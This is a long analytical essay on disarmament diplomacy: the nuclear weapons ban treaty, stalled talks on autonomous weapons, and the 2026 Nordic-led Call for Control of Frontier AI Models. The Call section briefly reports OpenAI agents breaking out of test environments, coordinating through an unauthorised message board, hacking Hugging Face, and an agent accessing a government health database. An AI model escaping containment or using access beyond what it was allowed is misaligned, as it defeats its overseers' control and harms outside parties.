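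At the end of the Vienna meeting, the Austrian government issued a pledge in its own name. It called on the NPT's members "to identify and pursue effective measures to fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons, as Fihn (2022), who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), recalled in *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties*. Austria also promised to cooperate with other governments, the Red Cross, international organisations and campaigners to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

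The "legal gap" was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no worldwide treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states denied there was a gap, since the NPT already commits its members to negotiate on disarmament. The pledge did not mention a ban treaty, so a government could endorse it while hoping for a different remedy, much as governments with different aims had accepted Norway's phrase about "unacceptable harm" in 2007.

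Austria gave up nothing by making this pledge. It was neutral, did not rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and had banned nuclear weapons from its territory by a constitutional law in 1999. The pledge was useful because other governments could join it, unlike Belgium's mine law. Austria circulated a short text for other states to endorse and renamed it the Humanitarian Pledge in 2015. Eventually 127 states signed on, which showed before negotiations began that a majority would support a treaty.

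Norway, which had started the conferences, was not among them. It belongs to NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons. The government that took office in October 2013 worried about the alliance, a concern its predecessors had set aside over cluster munitions.

### The treaty

The usual forum for such a treaty, the Conference on Disarmament, had negotiated nothing since 1996, so the supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. In October 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies, in a note that later leaked, to vote against negotiations and to stay away if they took place. It warned that a ban could interfere with allied defence planning. In December the Assembly approved negotiations by 113 votes to 35.

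The talks took place in New York in 2017 without any nuclear-armed state. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, after pressure from its parliament. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids members to host these weapons or to help anyone else with a banned activity. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed. In 2022 the members agreed that a state joining this way would have ten years to destroy its arsenal, with up to five more for unexpected difficulties, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. No nuclear-armed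 state has joined so far.

| Date | Event | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Oslo conference | 127 states |
| February 2014 | Nayarit conference, Mexico | 146 states |
| December 2014 | Vienna conference and Austrian pledge | 158 states; 127 later endorsed the pledge |
| December 2016 | UN vote to start negotiations | 113 in favour, 35 against, 13 abstentions |
| July 2017 | Vote on the treaty text | 122 in favour, 1 against, 1 abstention |
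| June 2022 | First meeting of members | 49 members, 34 observers |
| March 2025 | Third meeting of members | 55 members, 31 observers |
| November 2026 | First review conference opens | 75 states have joined |

The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. When the review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN report. Members and signatories together make up just over half the world's states. The treaty has passed the one-third mark at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might reach its tipping point, but it has grown much more slowly than the Mine Ban Treaty. More than 45 of the 122 states that voted for the text have not joined.

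Joining required little of most members. All had already renounced nuclear weapons, and most belonged to regional nuclear-free zones in Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia or the Pacific. South Africa had once built nuclear weapons but dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991.

NATO members would have to give up more, because alliance policy relies on American nuclear weapons and some members host them. The TPNW has no clause like the one on joint operations that helped Britain accept the cluster munitions ban, and its drafters could hardly have written one for allies whose defence plans depend on the threat to use nuclear weapons.

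### Stigma or division

Supporters expect the treaty to work by stigmatising nuclear weapons, since its members cannot disarm anyone by themselves. The first evidence they cite is divestment. In January 2018, six months after the vote, ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its holdings in companies that help to make nuclear weapons. By ICAN's count, the number of financial institutions investing in such companies fell from 338 in 2021 to 260 in early 2025. But Norway's state fund had begun excluding these companies more than ten years before the treaty, so investors' concern did not start with it. Despite the divestment, ICAN estimates that the nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, more than in any of the previous few years.

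The treaty's first meeting, in June 2022, coincided with Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, and its members condemned "any and all nuclear threats". That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners regard the G20 statement as a sign that the treaty's language had spread. The treaty may have helped, but governments had treated the use of nuclear weapons as almost unthinkable for decades, and by late 2022 even Russia's friends had their own reasons to want the threats to stop.

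American allies are a better test, because their governments have democratic publics and something to lose. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway attended the 2022 meeting as observers, as did Finland and Sweden, which were applying to join NATO (Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*). Germany told the meeting that it could not join the treaty because doing so would conflict with its NATO membership, but it offered to cooperate on practical matters. By the March 2025 meeting, the NATO observers had stopped attending. Japan also stayed away from that meeting, despite strong domestic pressure to attend and the Nobel Peace Prize awarded a few months earlier to a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors (Arms Control Association).

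Votes at the United Nations moved in both directions. Australia had opposed the yearly resolution supporting the treaty but abstained in 2022 under a new Labor government, which shows that the norm has some influence in an allied country with a sympathetic governing party. Australia has still not joined the treaty, although it sent the deputy speaker of its lower house to observe the 2026 conference, according to the newsletter of the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. Finland and Sweden had previously abstained but voted against the resolution in 2022, showing how quickly the norm lost influence once a government felt threatened.

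Critics say that the treaty has only hardened the division between states that rely on nuclear weapons and states that do not. Campaigners agree that the division exists. ICAN's Seth Shelden described a "clear divide" at NPT talks in 2025 but blamed the states that refuse to disarm (Shelden, 2025, *NPT PrepCom concludes; TPNW states point way forward*). The NPT's review conference has failed to agree on a final text three times in a row, most recently in 2026. The treaty did not cause the first two failures. In 2015, before the treaty existed, NPT members disagreed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

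Meanwhile, the nuclear-armed states have moved away from disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads will probably grow. Washington once feared that New Zealand's example would catch on in Japan. Some in Japan now want to relax the country's rule against admitting nuclear weapons. Kawasaki (2026) writes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that they expect the United States to offer new nuclear-armed cruise missiles for East Asia.

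The review conference closed on 4 December with a consensus declaration that rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). No state taking part had nuclear weapons, so consensus was easier to reach than at the NPT conference.

The members had more control over another part of the treaty, which obliges them to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in Kiribati. Both Kazakhstan and Kiribati are members. Before the conference, the British think tank BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) had called this work a key test of whether the treaty does more than prohibit nuclear weapons. The delegates agreed to set up an international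 mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

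## Autonomous weapons: national positions without a treaty

Campaigners first used the landmine method on an AI technology in April 2013, when non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Several of the founders, including Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams, had worked on the earlier bans. They again wanted a treaty and found small states willing to argue for one. The CCW has discussed the subject since 2014, but its members have not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

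### What counts as an autonomous weapon

According to UN guidance cited in Jurist's report on the 2026 talks, autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* defines them slightly differently, as weapons that do not need human authorisation for each attack. The difference matters if, for example, a soldier sends a drone to patrol a valley for an hour and destroy any tank it recognises. A government could say that the soldier intervened by choosing the valley and the type of target, so the drone is not autonomous under the first definition. The drone would still be autonomous under the second, because nobody approves the individual strikes.

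Both definitions would also cover some old weapons, including anti-personnel mines and the guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, though hardly any government wants to ban those guns.

States that want to remain free to develop autonomous weapons tend to prefer a narrow definition of them. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China listed five defining features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn by itself in ways its makers had not foreseen. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on its use, as it did that year, and continue to develop other autonomous weapons.

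Software makes the problem worse, because a drone that a pilot steers today may choose its own targets after an update and still look the same to an inspector. In 2013 the British group Article 36, co-founded by Richard Moyes, who had questioned Norway's 1 percent rule for cluster munitions, tried to avoid this problem by asking for "meaningful human control" over every attack. This shifts the focus from the machine to its user, who should know roughly what the weapon will hit, where and for how long, and be able to call it off. Most governments now accept that humans should keep some control, but they disagree about how much is meaningful.

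### Resolutions and policies instead of laws

The United States adopted the first national policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before any small state had acted. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets conditions for developing these weapons but does not forbid them.

Belgium went further in July 2018, but only through a non-binding resolution. Its House of Representatives asked the government to work for a worldwide ban on killer robots, to make sure that the Belgian armed forces never used them in operations, and to help the CCW agree on a definition of them. The resolution created no offence and did not bind companies, and a minister who ignored it would face political trouble at most. Belgium's earlier bans on mines and cluster munitions had changed its weapons act,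 so breaking them was a crime. The deputies could hardly have written a similar law in 2018, because it would have required the definition that they were asking diplomats to find.

Other governments made promises about diplomacy. Germany's governing parties rejected weapons outside human control in their coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021. In 2019 Canada's prime minister instructed his foreign minister to support efforts towards a ban, and in 2021 New Zealand announced that it would seek new international rules. No state appears to have passed a criminal law against autonomous weapons comparable to Belgium's 1995 law on mines. None of these countries destroyed a stockpile or closed a factory, so the promises were easy to make and gave other governments little reason to reconsider their positions.

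The refusal with the most serious consequences came from a company, the AI developer Anthropic. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Hiebert reports that Anthropic declined to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure that they would not fire on civilians or friendly troops. It also refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with American military contractors. OpenAI signed a replacement contract the same day. Its head of national security said that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not go directly into weapons. Some restraint therefore remained after the change of supplier, but the Pentagon showed that it could punish and replace a company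 that refused.

### Austria, Costa Rica and the votes in New York

Austria has done more than any other small state to keep autonomous weapons on the agenda. In August 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument, and in October 2022 it delivered a statement at the UN on behalf of 70 states. It had already used group proposals and joint statements in its campaign against nuclear weapons.

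In February 2023 Costa Rica invited the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean to a conference near San José, where more than 30 of them called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty containing both prohibitions and regulations. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it had no weapons of its own to renounce, but other governments could easily copy its conference. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration that September, and meetings followed in the Philippines and Sierra Leone. In April 2024, 144 states attended a conference in Vienna, where the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". This sequence is better evidence of imitation than anything that followed Belgium's resolution, although campaigners helped to organise the meetings and the Red Cross supported them.

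Austria also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a resolution. The first resolution, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and later ones moved gradually towards negotiations.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | In favour |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour |
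| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Support was broad from the start and has barely changed since 2024. The main change was that the United States joined Russia in opposition. In 2026 the other three votes against came from Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not say that the instrument should be binding, so governments that opposed a treaty could vote for the resolution or abstain.

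Major powers have also become less willing to sign voluntary texts. The first summit on responsible military AI was held in The Hague in 2023, and China endorsed its declaration. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Hiebert's account of the summits suggests that a common argument for voluntary rules, that the strongest states will accept them more readily than law, no longer holds for military AI.

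### Towards a mandate

In 2023 the CCW's member states told its group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft of these elements at each session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 states held this view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

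The experts agreed on a final text in September 2026, after American and Russian delegates had removed or weakened provisions that most others supported. Later that month, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and others, where ministers called for treaty talks to begin in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

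Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then put forward a formal proposal for the CCW's review conference. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol the same year. The seven did not list any weapons to prohibit. They wanted to settle the kind of document first and leave its contents to the negotiators. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but this account agrees with the press reports.

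Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The proposal still aimed for a protocol that would bind the states that joined it. Belgium warned that if the conference failed to adopt a treaty mandate, governments would have much less confidence that the CCW could deal with new threats.

Counts of the states that wanted a treaty vary with who counted and what they counted. Automated Decision Research lists 130 countries as supporters, whether or not they belong to the CCW. In the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. Reuters reported around 100 in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by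 2028*, published by The Jerusalem Post. The CCW has 128 parties, so on any of these counts most of them were at least willing to negotiate, though not all were firmly committed.

### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia went further and blocked the agenda. The delegates moved into informal sessions to get round the veto, but the observers remained shut out. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the exclusion of non-members led an Egyptian delegate to shout at the chair on the last day.

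The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. The opponents' main legal argument was that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most of the other governments replied that nobody had written those laws with automated targeting decisions in mind.

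Diplomats quoted in the Guardian's report accused Russia, one of the two main opponents, of filibustering but said that delegates from the other, the United States, had looked for a text everyone could accept. This is a fair description of their conduct, but both governments wanted a process without a binding result, and the final text gave them that.

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening the delegates had put all its key terms in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Løvold followed the wording through the last night.

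| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

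Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The governments that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The expert group now has until 2028 to draft a text. The parties will then decide by consensus whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni expects the process to establish which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

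Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International and formerly of ICAN, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, leaves office at the end of the year.

### Why nobody has walked out

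Canada responded to the CCW's failure in 1996, and Norway to its failure in 2006, by inviting willing governments to meet elsewhere. In 2026 several supporters of a treaty said it would have to come from outside the CCW. Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would now have to leave the CCW, but named none that planned to. No government appears to have publicly proposed a stand-alone process by early December.

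One reason may be that the outcome was harder to denounce than the one in 2006. That year the conference offered only one more meeting of experts, which campaigners could easily call a failure. This time the parties received a two-year task with a deadline, and the mandate included the word "instrument". One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". A government that started a rival process now would have to explain why it had accepted this mandate in November.

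The willing states would also have to do without Britain, France and Germany, which eventually accepted both earlier bans but now want something weaker than a protocol. A treaty without them could still work as a standard for judging other states, as Bower argues the mine ban did, but it would cover few of the armies that are investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

The General Assembly offers another way around the consensus rule. It opened the nuclear ban talks in 2016 with 113 votes, 50 fewer than the autonomous weapons resolution received in October 2026. But that resolution asked the CCW to negotiate rather than starting talks in New York. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munition treaty took that long, from the Oslo declaration to the Dublin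 text, but the governments involved had already promised to ban at least some of the weapons.

### Why the landmine method fits badly

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had predicted trouble for Stop Killer Robots in *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), arguing that the campaign borrowed its strategy from earlier humanitarian disarmament campaigns whose cases looked similar but were not. Landmines are a type of object that a treaty can define and an army can collect and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, to different degrees and at different moments. Asking governments to ban "killer robots" therefore invites argument about which weapons belong in the category. Governments at the CCW spent much of the following years on that argument.

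Their other main objection concerns the legal case against the weapons. Campaigners against mines argued, correctly, that every mine was indiscriminate. Early campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly argued that machines would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. But software can improve, and if a machine one day makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, this argument would favour the machine. Rosert and Sauer recommend relying more on the argument from human dignity, which holds that it is wrong to let an algorithm decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They also recommend a rule requiring human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

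Many armies now regard autonomy as the next stage of drone warfare. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is especially useful in a war like Ukraine's. Shaming therefore has less effect on these armies' governments than it had on governments whose soldiers no longer wanted a weapon.

Campaigners answer that existing law already has models for the treaty they want. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, finds a precedent for each part of a possible treaty, though it accepts that autonomous weapons are unusual. Disarmament treaties provide models for prohibitions, and human rights and environmental law contain duties to keep control over dangerous activities. The proposed treaty would begin with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, so it would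 not depend on a list of banned machines. It would also prohibit weapons that select targets without such control and weapons that target people, and regulate the rest.

This reply accepts much of the criticism, since a duty of control is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommend. Such a duty is also harder for campaigners to communicate than "ban landmines". The prohibition on machines that target people is the part most like the mine ban, and Stop Killer Robots complained after the conference that the new mandate would delay that prohibition.

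Campaigners can also point to reported victims in 2026, which they could not do in 2013. Press reports in August linked civilian deaths in Ukraine to autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. But the war is also convincing armies that they need autonomous drones. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had used such weapons only in select instances so far, so governments that want rules may still have time to agree on them before the weapons become common.

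## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, two months before the talks on autonomous weapons stalled in Geneva, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They had collected the signatures of 20 other leaders in about a week. It is the most prominent initiative that small states have led on frontier AI. But the signatories gave up nothing, and unlike the governments that met in Oslo in 2007, they set no date for a treaty.

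### The break-out and the warnings

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the company's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident as the General Assembly opened in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, reported that the panel warned current safeguards were "unravelling".

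Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, so governments could point to a public event in which one company's experiment had harmed an outsider. Such an event is easier to condemn than a dangerous ability that shows up only in a laboratory report. A second case emerged on 23 September, two days after the Call, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, one of the first signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

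The leaders mentioned such incidents in the Call without naming a company, but Støre seems to have acted mainly because of warnings from within the industry. In early September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone within a decade. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also warned about the pace of development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

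In 2026 the makers of frontier AI raised much of the alarm themselves, so Støre did not have to overcome an industry that insisted its product was safe. In the cluster munition campaign, by contrast, Belgian manufacturers denied making the weapon, then lobbied parliament to exempt their products.

The idea of a joint appeal came up about a week before the launch, at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, that was mainly about the Arctic. Støre and Stubb agreed to lead it. Over the following days they telephoned other governments, and Støre travelled to Canada to discuss it with the prime minister, Mark Carney, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). By comparison, five years passed between the Norwegian parliament's first request for action on cluster munitions and Støre's offer to lead talks. The Call's caution may be partly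 because governments could hardly agree on obligations in a week, though they had time to agree on a shared worry.

### What the leaders asked for

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has about 240 words before the signatures. It begins with the benefits of AI, then covers recent incidents and warnings. The leaders then declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that everyone must develop and use it in line with international law. They address their three demands to different groups.

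| Addressee | What the leaders call for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks | Who would make the testing mandatory |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions | Which incidents are serious, and when reporting should start |
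| UN member states | Exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | What the thresholds are, and what the states would do once they met |

The Call uses the word "mandatory" only in its demand on companies. Only a government could make the tests compulsory for all companies, and none of the signatories promised to do so. The demand on governments mostly concerns work that many of them had already begun, since it asks them to "further develop" standards, but it adds one definite task, shared incident reporting.

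The third demand is the most ambitious, but it is only for UN members to "explore" creating an institution. Norwegian news reports made it sound stronger. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a summary from the news agency NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the call's English text, it would convene states when AI systems cross a threshold. Only the NTB wording suggests that Washington might have to answer for an American company's model.

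The Call's signatories mostly say what others should do, and none of its demands requires them to stop, forgo or destroy anything. Canada could pay for a frontier model without contradicting the Call, provided that the developer tested it and gave independent evaluators access. Belgium's 1995 law on landmines bound its own companies, citizens and army. Even Austria's 2014 pledge on nuclear weapons, which required no sacrifice, was a promise about its own conduct.

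Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, made the same criticism in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), a report by the broadcaster NRK. He noted that the Call contained no treaty, obligation or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves. He suspected that politicians needed to show they were dealing with the problem but knew they had no power over American companies.

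### Who signed

The first 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 people from 20 countries, including Finland's president and prime minister. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, from Iceland to Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Germany is the largest economy on the list. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain or France at the launch.

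Canada, South Africa and Ireland had all helped lead earlier campaigns against mines or cluster munitions. Belgium, Austria and New Zealand, which had each taken a unilateral stand on an earlier weapon, were not among the first 22.

Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call less than nine months after they left the Mine Ban Treaty over the threat from Russia. Turkey signed too, and two months later EU diplomats named it among the governments resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. These countries evidently did not regard the Call as a constraint on their armed forces. That made signatures easier to collect, so a signature is weak evidence of what a government would accept in a treaty.

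The call remained open for signature. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories on 22 September, one country more than the day before. NRK's report of 28 September mentioned Støre and 22 other leaders, which fits that count. Twenty-one countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, far below the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might reach its tipping point. Austria's pledge eventually gained the support of 127 states, but that took more than a year.

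### The comparison Støre chose

In his interview with NTB at the launch, Støre compared AI with nuclear technology rather than with cluster munitions, although he had been foreign minister when Norway took up the campaign against them in 2006. He said that nuclear technology can produce power or a weapon, and that the world therefore created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections make the technology safer. Cluster munitions do not seem to have come up in the Norwegian debate about the Call either.

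The two precedents suggest different strategies. Norway and its partners banned cluster munitions without the United States, Russia or China, hoping that stigma would eventually affect those countries too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was largely the work of Washington and Moscow, and IAEA inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. An AI arrangement like the treaty would need the consent of the countries where the leading developers are based. Støre accepted this, saying that progress depended heavily on the United States and China, and that there was deep unease about AI's destructive potential in both countries.

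The nuclear comparison also suited Norway's position in 2026. In 2006 Norway had its own cluster shells to suspend and test, and its findings embarrassed Britain. It has no frontier model to suspend or test. When NRK asked what an appeal would change, Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, said that with the most advanced research in a few companies in a few countries, Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had.

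Støre had announced a conference of his own in 2006, but this time he would not say who should take the initiative further, or whether that should happen in the UN or regionally. He pointed to the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that France was chairing, because an agreement there would include the United States.

Stubb came closer than Støre to discussing renunciation, and rejected it. In the Finnish announcement, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb says the three ways of dealing with AI are to compete, cooperate or withdraw, and calls cooperation the right one. In the Norwegian version of the quotation, the third option is to slow development down. Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop only as fast as people could keep control of them, but he did not say how fast that was or who would decide.

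### The great powers' answers in New York

AI was the main subject of the General Assembly's opening week. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had done so four years earlier. On 22 September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Like Støre, he cited the nuclear precedent, recalling that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared danger to their existence (정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*).

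President Trump said the same day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). He drew a parallel with climate change (Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026)). He may have had Guterres's framework in mind as much as the Call. He also promised that the United States would watch AI closely through its Justice Department and lead the field "safely and responsibly". He objected to letting other countries decide what is safe, and a treaty of small states would not overcome that objection.

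On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting, arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons. Altman and Amodei spoke, as did Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. According to Aguirre's summary, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The first two demands in the Call are close to these requests, so the companies may have found them easy to accept.

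Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council against letting talks between governments turn into "global governance" of AI. The Chinese ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But NRK reported that China had still not signed the Call by 28 September. China has similarly voted for the landmine ban at the UN but stayed outside the treaty. The United States and China can each veto any binding decision by the Council, so the meeting could publicise the risk but not regulate it without their agreement.

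The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in New York shortly afterward, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). The deal overlaps with the Call's demand for shared reporting of serious incidents, but it covers only the two countries, neither of which had signed the Call. It came so soon after the Call's launch that Norway and Finland probably had little to do with it.

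It still matters for small states, because it shows that Washington will make some arrangements on AI safety with a rival while refusing anything that resembles global governance. A small state might therefore achieve more by persuading the two powers to share what they learn from incidents than by inviting them into a new institution. The risk is that the two powers settle AI safety between themselves and tell other countries only what they choose to.

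### Critics who wanted more, or something else

Two groups of critics found the Call too weak, for different reasons. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told NRK that it had no real power, since Støre's signature does not control what an American company researches. He thought such appeals might be useful in the long run, but saw this one as further proof that Europe regulates when it should also be innovating. But in October, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) described him as positive about Norway taking the initiative on international control.

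The other critics wanted governments to impose rules at once. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for cooperation but demanded that every country introduce four measures:

- licensing that makes companies guarantee their systems are safe and controllable, both before they develop them and before they release them
- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
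- a halt to the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- exclusion from the national market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

These demands are closer than anything in the Call to what Belgium did, because each government would act at home without waiting for the others. A halt to dangerous development would make little immediate difference in a country without a frontier developer. A small state could, however, apply market exclusion to foreign companies that already sell products there. Its own businesses would then lose access to those products, and a company might rather lose a small market than change its models.

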